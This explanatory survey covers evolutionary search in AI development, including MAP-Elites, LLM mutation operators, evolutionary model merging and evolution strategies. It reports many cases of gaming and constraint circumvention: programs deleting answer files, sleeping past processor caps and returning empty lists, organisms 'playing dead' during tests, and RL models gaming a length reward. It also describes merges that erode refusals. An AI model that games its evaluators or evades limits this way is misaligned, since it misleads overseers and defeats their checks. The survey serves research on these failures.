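# Evolutionary and open-ended search in AI development, and the behaviors it selects

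## How evolutionary search works and what counts as gaming

Evolutionary search is a family of computing methods that improve a design by repeatedly varying it, scoring the variants and building on those that score well. Engineers have long used it to design circuits, lenses and walking robots. In AI development, the design being varied, called the candidate, may be a neural network's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. It may also be a program, a prompt, or the code of an agent, which is a language model plus the software it uses to edit files and run tools. The method requires a way to score candidates but no theory of why some are better than others. Sometimes the highest-scoring candidate does not do the task. Researchers call this gaming, reward hacking or objective hacking, and their examples go back to the 1990s.

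Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand accounts from the field, reduce evolution to replication, variation and selection, none of which depends on biology. A computer replicates by copying a data structure and varies the copy by changing some of its elements. For selection they draw a comparison with horse breeding. A breeder mates the fastest horses; a researcher writes a fitness function, an automatic measure of quality, and gives the high scorers more offspring. (Some experiments have no fitness function. In those, digital organisms compete for memory and processor time, and the ones that copy themselves fastest fill the population.)

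### The loop

One example is a program that packs items into bins that hold 10 units each. Items arrive one at a time, and the program must place each one before the next arrives. The goal is to use as few bins as possible.

The search starts with a candidate that can be poor as long as it runs. For example, it might put each item into the newest bin if there is room and otherwise open another. Given items of size 6, 7, 4 and 3, it uses three bins. The 7 does not fit beside the 6, the 4 does not fit beside the 7, and the 3 joins the 4.

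The next step is variation. A mutation operator, meaning anything that produces new candidates from old ones, makes several altered copies. One copy has a syntax error and crashes. Another opens a new bin for every item. A third puts each item in the oldest open bin with room for it.

An evaluator runs each copy and gives it a score. The crashed program gets no score. The second program uses four bins, and the third needs only two because it puts the 4 with the 6 and the 3 with the 7. A good evaluator would use many lists of items, since a program can do well on a single list by luck.

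Next, the search chooses parents. It might keep only the best program, draw at random from the better half, or weight the draw by score. Selection pressure means how strongly, and for how many rounds, the search favors high scorers as parents. The loop then repeats, with the third program now a likely parent, until the time or money budget runs out.

The score is the only information about quality that this loop uses. That makes the method useful when nobody can write the goal as a formula and follow its slope, for instance because the score comes from a simulator. But with just the score to guide it, a search that keeps only the best program can get stuck at a local optimum. Every small change then makes the program worse, and reaching a much better one would take several steps that lower the score first.

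### Language models as mutation operators

For most of the field's history the mutations were random. This works tolerably for the weights of a neural network, where a small change in the numbers usually means a small change in behavior. Code is less forgiving: swap one symbol and the program may do something entirely different, or nothing. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, named this as one of the main obstacles to evolving programs, and proposed that a language model should write the edits instead. (The first author, Joel Lehman, also led the 2018 collection.)

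Their mutation operator was a "diff model", a language model with 300 million parameters trained on changes programmers made to files on the code-hosting site GitHub. Given a file and a commit message, which is a programmer's short description of a change, the model produces a plausible edit. To get a mutation, the researchers supplied a message such as "Changed make_walker function" and the model generated the change.

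Researchers compared a diff model, a language model that proposes code edits, with random mutation at repairing a short program meant to add four bits and return the remainder after division by two. They planted up to five bugs, first misnaming the four variables one by one, then changing the two to a three, and measured how often a single mutation fixed everything. Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with all five in place it produced no working program in 100,000 trials. The diff model could still fix all five in one step. Its success rate fell mainly when the fifth bug was added, which suggests that it handled the four misnamed variables as one problem. The test is tiny and the bugs are artificial, but it shows that a language model can make several changes that only work together.

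In the larger main experiment, Lehman and colleagues evolved Python programs that describe two-dimensional robots made of masses and springs, and scored each robot by how far it traveled in a simulator. Each run began from one mediocre hand-written program and evaluated 1,024,000 variants. The diff model's training data contained no such robots.

A specially trained model was unnecessary. In the four-bit test, general models available through OpenAI's interface did better than the diff model when the researchers gave them suitable instructions. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) used an even simpler method, which put one to three parent programs into the prompt and took the model's continuation as the offspring. With a model of 6 billion parameters, roughly 30% of the offspring were valid robots. A search can still work at that rate because the evaluator discards the failures.

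Current systems divide the work the same way. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator, which is a language model that rewrites some of the better programs, and an evaluator, which is ordinary deterministic code that runs each new program and returns a number. The generator contains extensive programming knowledge, but the evaluator checks only what its author wrote down. A generator that can make five coordinated changes to repair a bug could presumably make five to exploit a loophole, though the bug test doesn't show which it would find first.

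### Archives and open-ended search

The packing search described so far keeps only the current high scorers, so after some rounds the survivors may all be minor variations on one idea. An archive guards against this by storing past candidates and letting the search draw parents from them, including candidates that are not the best.

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, described an archive that many later systems use, MAP-Elites. The user picks a performance measure $f(x)$ for a candidate $x$, and also a few features $b(x)$ that say what kind of candidate it is. For packing programs, $f$ could be the (negative) number of bins and the features could be the length of the program and its running time. The algorithm cuts the range of each feature into intervals, which gives a grid of cells, and then proceeds as follows:

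1. Generate some initial candidates at random, measure their performance and features, and put each in its cell. Where two land in the same cell, keep the better one.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and mutate the candidate in it.
3. Measure $f$ and $b$ for the offspring. If its cell is empty, or holds something worse, the offspring moves in. Otherwise discard it.
4. Go back to step 2.

A candidate thus competes only with others of its kind. A short, slow packing program stays in the archive as long as it is the best of the short, slow ones, even if a long, fast program beats it easily, and both have the same chance of becoming a parent. This method, called quality-diversity search, produces a collection of good candidates of many kinds instead of one winner. The robot experiment in the 2022 paper used height, width and mass as features on a 12 × 12 × 12 grid of 1,728 cells, and nearly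 all the starting programs led to a nearly full grid.

Diversity also helps the search for a single best answer, according to Mouret and Clune, because an improvement for one cell often comes from mutating the occupant of a distant one. They posted the paper as a preliminary draft and warned that its data might change, but the packing case illustrates the principle. A trick that first appears in a slow program may become valuable once a later edit speeds that program up. An archive has no mechanism for separating legitimate tricks from cheats, so a program that exploits the evaluator and lands in a cell of its own stays there and produces offspring like any other. Programs that don't exploit the evaluator also survive elsewhere in the grid, which they might not in a search that keeps only the top scorers.

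Other archives don't use a grid. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, store every version of an evolving software project in a tree, with each new version under its parent. They sample parents based on score and number of existing children, so that promising versions with few children also get selected. They exclude versions that crash and give every other version some chance of selection.

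Researchers often call such searches open-ended, and the word has a loose sense and a strict one. Loosely, an open-ended search keeps collecting new and different candidates as starting points and does not converge on one best answer. The strict sense comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, who define it relative to an observer. The observer watches a sequence of artifacts and tries to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after the first $t$ artifacts. The sequence is novel if, for an observer who stops learning at any time $t$, something harder to predict always lies further ahead:

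$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is learnable if a longer history always makes a given later artifact easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

An open-ended system keeps producing things that are new to an observer, and what the observer has already seen helps them predict what comes next. A television showing random static is not open-ended, because an observer soon learns the statistics of the static and after that nothing is new. A television that jumps at intervals to an arbitrary new channel is not open-ended either. It stays surprising, but the channels already seen do not help to predict the next one.

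Taken literally, the definition requires endless novelty, but working systems eventually stop producing it. Hughes and colleagues allow for this with a finite version of the definition. Their example is AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world and whose novelty begins to level off after about a month of training. The 2022 paper on evolving programs similarly distinguishes weak open-endedness, which reaches a plateau, from strong open-endedness, which never does; its authors thought no existing algorithm came close to the strong kind. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places current systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents and calls the whole range open-ended. The packing search belongs near the static end because its goal is fixed and even a large grid eventually fills up.

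### Gaming, constraint circumvention and genuine solutions

Suppose the evaluator for packing programs only counts the bins in a program's answer. A program that returns an empty list uses zero bins, so it beats every program that packs the items. This is gaming, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

Suppose next that the evaluator does check that every item is in a bin, and allows each program one second of running time. One program starts a background process that the clock does not cover, lets it run for ten minutes and returns an excellent packing. The items really are packed. What the program evaded was the time limit, and getting round a limit on time, memory, access or permitted edits, instead of working within it, is constraint circumvention. A genuine solution does the intended task within the intended limits. (When writers call the outcome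 of a search benign, this is the sense to have in mind.)

The two failures need different fixes. The researcher can fix the empty list with a better score. A better score wouldn't stop the background process, because the packing was good, so the researcher has to enforce the limit. A single candidate can do both, and the boundary blurs in practice. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, also separates gamed objectives from broken constraints, and the boundary blurs there too.

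All these definitions depend on what somebody intended, which is not in the evaluator's code. Whether a result surprised the researchers is a poor substitute, because valid solutions can also be surprising. One team in the 2018 collection used MAP-Elites to find gaits for a six-legged robot, with the share of time each foot spent on the ground as the features. They assumed that the cell in which no foot touches the ground would stay empty, but the search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues list this among the valid solutions. This seems right, since the researchers had asked for the fastest gait of every kind, and walking on elbows was one kind.

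A second robot example is harder to classify. Researchers were using MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up, they disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, and expected clumsy pushing. The search instead found movements that struck the box at an angle that forced the fingers apart, so the arm could hold the box firmly and carry it. The box did move, so the score was accurate. Whether this counts as gaming depends on the purpose of the experiment, which the recorded movement does not reveal. The movement is a genuine and good solution if the disabled gripper stood for damage the robot should cope with, but it circumvents the constraint if the researchers wanted to know what an arm can do without grasping. The 2018 account takes the second view, describing the movement as undermining the experimenters' intent.

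### The record before language models

Most of the older cases are more clear-cut. GenProg, an automatic program repair system, evolves changes to a faulty program and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. In another project, the researchers had capped processor use to stop runaway programs, and the search produced programs that slept forever and never reached the cap because they did no computation while asleep.

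A third repair experiment, also described by Lehman and colleagues, scored programs by how close their output came to the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, though all of them were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran. With nothing to compare against, the test function gave full marks to that program and to the rest of the population, so selection no longer favored any program over another.

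The digital organisms are the best-known case. Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs adapt to high mutation rates, in work that Wilke and colleagues published in 2001. To rule out mutations that made an organism copy itself faster, he set the system to pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminate the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the surviving organisms stopped replicating when they received them. They therefore appeared dead during the test, even though they copied themselves faster than their ancestors outside it.

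Ofria then gave the test random inputs like those in the normal environment. That helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could then replicate faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally tracked replication rates along each lineage and removed, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

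The organisms were short programs with no representation of Ofria or of being tested, though their behavior looks like deception and the 2018 account playfully calls it "playing dead". Random mutation produced some that stopped on a particular input, the filter removed those that did not stop, and the behavior spread as these steps repeated. Random changes were the only source of variation here, as in the early repair systems, so a flawed test and enough selection can produce gaming without a language model or any intelligence in the mutation operator.

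The anecdotes cannot show how often evolution exploits loopholes. The collection's organizers asked colleagues for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and printed 32 anecdotes, so uneventful runs were excluded by design. The organizers do claim that exploiting a loophole is often simpler for evolution than achieving the desired outcome. In the repair cases, at least, the researchers eventually got working programs after changing the score or forbidding certain behavior.

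### Selecting an artifact or changing a model

The exploit in the sorting case was in one program, and deleting that program removes it. Much the same holds when a language model writes the edits, provided that its weights stay fixed, because the search selects programs without changing the model's dispositions. After a thousand rounds of proposing and scoring edits, the archive may be full of programs that return empty lists, but someone who asks the model for a sorting function without showing it the archive will get an answer from the same distribution as before the search.

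Reinforcement learning, the training method in which reward adjusts the weights, changes a model's dispositions directly. A model that earns reward by fooling tests in training may go on fooling tests elsewhere. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, which a model learns during such training, from specification gaming, in which a finished model exploits flaws in the task it is given, and adds that the second may often arise from the first. Gaming by a frozen language model in a search is the second kind, because the search doesn't change the weights. If the model tends to fool tests, it learned to in training, and the search gives it thousands of chances to do so and keeps the outputs that score well.

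Evolutionary search can change how a model behaves even when its weights stay fixed. High-scoring parents usually go into the prompt, so one successful exploit becomes a pattern for later edits, and the model's output shifts during the run. In the system of Yu and colleagues, one agent rewrites its own prompt files and those of a second agent over 100 rounds. The combined agent can come to behave quite differently even though the underlying language model is unchanged. Some searches also retrain the mutation operator. In the robot experiment, Lehman and colleagues fine-tuned the diff model on edits that MAP-Elites had accepted in earlier runs, which greatly improved its results. If those edits had exploited a bug in the simulator, the fine-tuning would have taught the model to write more of them.

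The distinction mostly disappears when the candidates are sets of weights, because the winning artifact is then a model, and whatever produced its score remains in every later use.

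## Evolutionary model merging

Model merging combines the weights of several trained models into one new model, with no further training. The models being merged are usually fine-tuned, meaning they are copies of one general model that different groups have trained further on, say, mathematics or Japanese text. Merging is cheap enough for hobbyists and has become popular. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) estimated in *MERGE³* that merges made up around 30% of the entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Most people who merge models choose the proportions by trial and error.

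Evolutionary merging uses a search to choose how to combine the source models. The search varies a recipe, which is a short list of numbers that specifies the combination, and an evaluator scores the model that each recipe produces. The changes to the recipe come from a random number generator rather than a language model. The search selects a whole model, though, including any dispositions that the evaluator didn't test.

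### Task vectors, TIES and DARE

The simplest merge is a weighted average of two models' weights. Merges of language models more often use task vectors. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ is the list of weights of the general model and $\theta_k$ the weights of a copy fine-tuned for task $k$, the task vector is the difference between them:

$$\tau_k = \theta_k - \theta_{\text{base}}.$$

If fine-tuning moved one weight from 1.0 to 1.3, the entry for that weight is 0.3. To merge, one adds scaled task vectors back to the base model:

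$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_k \lambda_k \tau_k,$$

where $\lambda_k$ sets how much of each model's change goes in.

It is not obvious that this should work at all, and for unrelated models it generally doesn't. The order of the units inside a network's layers is arbitrary, so unit 12 in one network has nothing to do with unit 12 in another that started from different random weights, and averaging them produces nonsense. Fine-tuned copies of one base model keep the same order. They also stay close together, which matters because of a bound that Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give for the plain average of two models:

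$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{avg}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \tfrac{L}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a measure of error, and $L$ limits how quickly its slope can change. The averaged model's loss can exceed the average loss of its two sources by at most an amount that grows with the square of the distance between them.

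Task vectors can still interfere with each other. TIES, one of the standard remedies, keeps the largest entries of each task vector and sets the rest to zero. For each weight, it then finds the sign with the larger total change across the models and averages only the entries with that sign. Suppose three models changed a weight by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2. A plain average gives +0.2, while TIES discards the −0.2 and gives +0.4. DARE instead sets entries of a task vector to zero at random with probability $p$ and divides the rest by $1-p$, so at $p = 0.5$ about half the entries become zero and the others double. This keeps the expected total change the same and leaves fewer entries that can conflict. People often apply DARE first and TIES afterwards.

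### A Japanese math model from three parents

Each of these methods has settings, which Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) chose by evolutionary search in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*. The team, at Sakana AI in Tokyo, wanted a model that could solve math problems in Japanese. They started from Shisa Gamma 7B, a Japanese model, and two English math models, WizardMath 7B and Abel 7B. All three descend from Mistral 7B, a general model with about 7 billion weights.

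Akiba and colleagues searched two spaces. In parameter space, the search blends the models' weights with DARE and TIES. The method allows separate settings for every layer, but these brought no notable improvement, which they attribute to the small amount of scoring data. The model they report therefore uses only six numbers, two for each source model: a density, which is the share of its task vector to keep, and a weight, which is its $\lambda$.

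The search algorithm was CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It keeps a bell-shaped cloud of probability over the settings and draws each candidate from it:

$$x_i = m + \sigma y_i, \qquad y_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C).$$

The center $m$ is the current best guess, $\sigma$ is the step size, and the matrix $C$ sets the shape of the cloud of candidates. After scoring a batch, the algorithm moves $m$ toward the best candidates and stretches $C$ in their direction. If recipes scored well when two weights rose together, the next batch varies those two together more often. Akiba and colleagues started every value at 0.5 and ran 1,000 trials. Their batch-size formula gives nine candidates per round for six values, so the search had about 111 rounds.

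In data-flow space, the search keeps each layer's weights fixed and changes which layers a token, the unit of text a model processes, passes through. Two of the source models have 64 layers in total. Allowing any sequence of 60 steps would give roughly $10^{109}$ routes, so the team lined up three copies of the 64 layers in order and let the search switch each of the 192 slots on or off. That still leaves about $10^{58}$ combinations. A layer may also receive input unlike its training input, so the search tuned a matrix of factors that scale the signal passing from one layer to another. Setting these factors to 1 in the evolved model lowered its performance by more than 20 percent.

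For scoring, the team needed problems that the source models had not already seen. Early attempts used the training set of GSM8K, a collection of English grade-school math word problems, but failed because open math models had trained on it, so the team switched to the test set. They reserved its first 250 problems, which already had a Japanese translation, for the final test and translated the other 1,069 for scoring. An answer counted as correct if the last number in it was right and a language detector identified the reasoning as Japanese.

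| Model | Japanese math (% correct) | General Japanese (average of nine tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma 7B | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath 7B | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel 7B | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| DARE and TIES, settings from a popular guide | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| WizardMath, fine-tuned on the 1,069 problems | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Search in parameter space | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Search in data-flow space | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both in turn | 55.2 | 66.2 |

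The comparison with the guide's settings is the most informative because the source models and merging method are the same and only the six numbers differ. Searching for those numbers raised the score by nearly 17 points. Fine-tuning any single source model on the same 1,069 problems did less well. The advantage of using both spaces is less certain, because the scores of 55.2% and 52.0% differ by only eight problems out of 250 (138 against 130).

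The search also held up when some of the source models were irrelevant. When Akiba and colleagues added eight such models, including German, Arabic and biomedical ones, and slightly modified the search, the score fell from 50.0 to 40.8. With larger, 13-billion-weight models, parameter-space search reached 31.2%, compared with 13.2% and 8.0% for the two source models. One data-flow run on these models skipped layer 30 of the math model at the start of the route. Removing only that layer from the original math model, without merging, raised its score from 8% to 10%.

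### Newer and cheaper searches

Sakana's 2025 successor, *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025), argues that fixed groups of weights, such as layers, restrict what a merging search can find. Its algorithm, M2N2, keeps an archive of whole models and merges two at a time. It picks a random split point in the list of weights and a random mixing ratio, then blends the parents in that ratio before the split and in the reverse ratio after it. The child enters the archive if it beats the worst model there. Because children can become parents, split points accumulate over the generations.

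M2N2 protects diversity without a grid of the kind MAP-Elites uses. Each scoring problem $x_j$ instead has a limited amount of reward $c_j$ to give out, which the models that solve it share:

$$f(\theta_i) = \sum_j \frac{s(x_j\mid\theta_i)}{z_j+\epsilon}\,c_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_k s(x_j\mid\theta_k),$$

where $s$ is a model's score on the problem and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If ten models in the archive solve a problem worth 1, each gets 0.1, while a model that is alone in solving some other problem gets the full 1. A weak model with one rare skill can therefore survive. When the algorithm chooses a second parent, it favors models that do well where the first does badly, which Abrantes and colleagues call attraction.

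One experiment used M2N2 to merge a math specialist with a specialist in a simulated web shop. Averaged over the two tests, M2N2 scored 63.5, compared with 49.1 for CMA-ES, which tuned 32 per-layer mixing values, and 47.6 for the better source model. Removing the movable split point lowered the score by about two points. Removing attraction lowered it by half a point, which is within the spread of the three runs, so the evidence that attraction helps is weak. Despite its higher average, the merged model solved only 40% of the math test problems, compared with 74% for the math specialist.

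The search in this experiment scored merges on 1,319 problems from the GSM8K training set, which Akiba and colleagues had found unusable. The final test used different problems, so the reported figures are not inflated. The search may still have favored merges that kept memorized answers over merges that could calculate.

Cost has been the other preoccupation. Mencattini and colleagues estimate that the 1,000-trial search by Akiba's team would take well over a month on one high-end consumer graphics card, nearly all of it spent answering scoring problems. Their method, MERGE³, asks each candidate only a small random sample of the problems and predicts the other answers with item response theory, a statistical model from the design of school tests. It gives model $m$ a list of abilities $\gamma_m$ and problem $i$ a list of required abilities $\alpha_i$ and a difficulty $\beta_i$, and puts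 the chance of a correct answer at

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_i^{\top}\gamma_m+\beta_i)}.$$

Mencattini and colleagues assume that a merged model's abilities are a weighted sum of the source models' abilities, which avoids estimating the merged model's abilities from scratch. Scoring then needs only 2% of the data and about one-fiftieth of the compute, and the merged models reach competitive accuracy on Japanese math.

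*Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) is a free library from the same group that implements the approach. It offers 19 evolutionary algorithms and six merging methods, which users can run from a graphical interface without writing code. When the group repeated the Japanese math experiment with only 100 scoring problems, the merged model beat each of its sources by 10 to 20%. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the group, still describes the computation required as the bottleneck of evolutionary merging.

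### What a merging search could exploit

The repair program could delete its answer files because it was code running on the researchers' machine. A merging recipe is a list of mixing values or layer switches. Neither the recipe nor a merged model that only writes text for an evaluator can open a file or change a test. This rules out most of the exploits in the older record, but others remain.

Overfitting, or fitting the scoring problems instead of the skill behind them, is the most likely failure. Any score is partly luck. If a model can solve a fraction $p$ of all such problems and is scored on $n$ of them, the typical error in its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a model that can solve half, that is about 1.5 percentage points with 1,069 problems, 5 with 100, and 11 with 20. A search that picks the best of 1,000 candidates tends to pick a lucky one, so the winner's score overstates its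 ability. A search that tunes six numbers has little room to fit a thousand answers, but one that tunes hundreds of switches and scaling factors has more. For the data-flow search, Akiba and colleagues held back 200 of the scoring problems to choose the final version.

Testing a merged model on only a sample of problems can also make its score misleading. In the basic MERGE³ formula, a sample of 2% of the problems gets 2% of the weight in the score, and predictions supply the other 98%. A refined version gives the observed answers more weight. The predictions assume that the source models' abilities blend smoothly. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that merging can damage a model through interference between weights, but defend the assumption because they care only about merges that improve performance. A merged model that had lost an ability could still get credit for it on problems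 it wasn't tested on. In their tests, the new estimates came closer to true accuracy than older ones did, but a search selects for extreme scores, where estimates are most likely to be wrong.

Automerger is a cruder example. It repeatedly picks two models at random from the top 20 of the public Open LLM Leaderboard and merges them with random settings. Merged models that score well enter the ranking and can be merged again, so the process is an evolutionary search with the leaderboard as its evaluator. Akiba and colleagues predict that it will produce models that overfit the leaderboard's tasks, but they give no measurements. Automerger's creator said the aim was more to learn about merging than to build better models.

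Akiba and colleagues' own evaluator also had a loophole, because it checked the final number and the language but not the reasoning. A merge could have been scored as correct for giving the right number after irrelevant Japanese text. Akiba and colleagues read some of the newly correct answers from a data-flow merge and found no such cases. In some, the math model had reasoned correctly but in English, and the merged model did so in Japanese. In others, the math model had misread the problem or made an error that the merged model avoided.

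Neither Akiba and colleagues nor Abrantes and colleagues describe a merge that gamed its evaluator, or an experiment designed to provoke one. Their main safeguard was to test on fresh problems, which exposes overfitting but would not catch a flaw that the scoring and the final test share, such as not checking the reasoning. The lack of reported gaming is therefore only weak evidence that merging searches avoid it.

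### Safety training the score does not measure

Selection doesn't protect an ability that has no effect on the score. For example, the data-flow merge in the table scored higher than both its parents on Japanese math but lower than either on general Japanese. The parameter-space merge did much better on general Japanese, scoring above all three of its source models, although one of the nine general tasks is Japanese math, which accounts for about half of the gain over Shisa Gamma by the published breakdown. Abrantes and colleagues report a similar benefit in image generation, where a merge scored only on Japanese captions during the search also understood English ones.

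Refusing harmful requests is an ability of this kind. A model that learned to refuse during fine-tuning stores that change in its task vector, mixed in with everything else it learned. A recipe with $\lambda = 0.4$ applies 40% of the change, TIES may drop or override small entries, and DARE deletes entries at random. If a recipe that weakens refusals scores one point higher on math, a math-only search selects it. Akiba and colleagues note that their study did not cover alignment, which is training a model to follow its developers' intentions, and caution that their models may produce flawed output.

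In a 2024 paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud and colleagues tested several popular merging methods and found that the methods pass on misalignment from the source models along with expertise.

Later results differ, probably in large part because of which models were merged. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) measured ten pairwise merges of five task-specific models and found that, without an attack, compliance with harmful requests stayed near zero. Results were worse when one of the merged models had no safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended instruction-tuned models, which have learned to follow requests, with their own base models, in proportions from 10% to 90%. As the base model's share rose, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, fell to about the base models' level of 43 to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous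 knowledge hardly moved, staying between 60 and 62% for one of the two model families. The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. That may be true, but the merge is less safe than someone expecting the instruction-tuned model's behavior would assume.

Counting refusals can also miss gradual change. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes merges whose answers stayed below the toxicity level that would trigger a refusal, while the models' internal activity drifted away from that of a safety-trained model.

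Merging can also restore safety. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues treat alignment as a task vector and blend it into specialist models, which makes them safer while keeping them useful. Even harmless fine-tuning data can erode safety training. *SafeMERGE* addresses this by merging in layers from a safety-aligned model only where the fine-tuned layers have departed from safe behavior.

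For an evolutionary search, the more direct remedy is to score safety along with the task. Hammoud and colleagues did this with merging methods that tune their settings on data, adding generated safety examples to that data so that alignment became another skill to maximize. The score has to cover each safety skill that matters. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Rocha and colleagues (2026) merged two versions of a small model, one trained to classify how harmful a request is and the other to refuse adversarial requests. They report that the refusal skill overwrote the classification skill, so a search that scored only refusals would have rated such a merge a success.

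## Evolution strategies compared with reinforcement learning

Evolution strategies (ES) change a model's weights directly, whereas merging searches only tune how to combine the weights of existing models. ES adds random noise to every weight and moves the model toward the noisy copies that score best. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a language model against a score, and it has a reputation for producing models that game that score. In one direct comparison, reinforcement learning sometimes produced a gaming model and ES never did. This counts against the view that evolutionary search is especially prone to gaming, but the experiment was small and its result has several possible explanations.

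### Adding noise to every weight

Evolution strategies date from the 1960s. Earlier work applied them to neural networks with at most a few million weights and used 10,000 or more noisy copies per round. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with billions of weights and used only 30 copies. Each round goes as follows:

1. For each of $N$ copies, draw a list of random numbers $\varepsilon_n$ from a bell curve, one number for every weight in the model.
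2. Give copy $n$ the weights $\theta + \sigma\varepsilon_n$, where $\theta$ is the current model and $\sigma$ is a small noise scale, such as 0.001.
3. Score each copy on the training problems, and rescale the scores so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. Call the results $R_n$.
4. Update the model:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_n\,\varepsilon_n,$$

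where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

If two copies of a single weight get noise of +1 and −1 and score 0.6 and 0.4, respectively, their rescaled scores are +1 and −1. The average in the formula is then 1, so the weight rises by $\alpha$. A weight that has no effect on the score also moves, in whichever direction its noise happened to have in the better copies.

The next parent is the old model plus a blend of all 30 noise lists, weighted by score. The method discards every copy after the round and keeps no archive. Its noise always spreads equally in every direction, whereas CMA-ES, which tuned the merging recipes, adapts the shape of its noise distribution as it searches.

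Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies mainly with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, one model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The algorithm scores the answers, compares each with the group's average, and adjusts the weights so that the tokens in above-average answers become more likely. Evolution strategies instead try out varied copies of the model, and in this implementation each copy always writes its most likely next token.

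### Accuracy on Countdown

The main accuracy test was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. One puzzle might ask the model to make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, which it can do with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues trained seven models on 200 puzzles and tested them on 2,000 others. Evolution strategies scored higher than reinforcement learning on all seven models. They raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best of five reinforcement learning setups reached 43.8%.

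Independent results are less one-sided. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the same ES code on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by three or four points. The gap was much larger on Countdown with the smallest Llama model, where GRPO reached 37.6% and evolution strategies 15.2%. Qiu's team had reported a similar 16.8% for evolution strategies on that model, but no more than 14.9% for any reinforcement learning method, so most of the disagreement is about how well the reinforcement learning ran. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found evolution strategies slightly ahead on four tasks when they ran for 300 rounds. The two methods are probably about equally accurate, and the weak reinforcement learning baselines from Qiu's team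 are also a reason for caution about the gaming comparison.

### Rewarding short answers

For that comparison, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions briefly. The reward for an answer $y$ to question $k$ was

$$R = -\lvert \mathrm{len}(y) - \mathrm{len}(s_k)\rvert,$$

where $s_k$ is the shortest correct answer and len counts characters. The training set had two questions: 3 + 5, with the answer "8", and whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with the answer "No". Eight other questions served as the test, such as the capital of France.

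This reward depends only on the answer's length. When the question asks for the capital of France, "Milan" or any other five-character string gets the maximum reward because it is as long as "Paris".

Without an extra constraint, GRPO sometimes found this loophole. The gaming models gave short answers made of nonsense symbols instead of words. The usual constraint is a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities for the next token have moved from the original model's, and the penalty subtracts it from the reward:

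$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large if the model starts writing symbols where the original would have written words. Qiu and colleagues tried GRPO with $\beta$ at zero and at ten values from 0.01 to 1. They ran evolution strategies at three noise scales without a penalty. They ran each setting four times for 1,000 rounds, and both methods generated the same number of answers per prompt.

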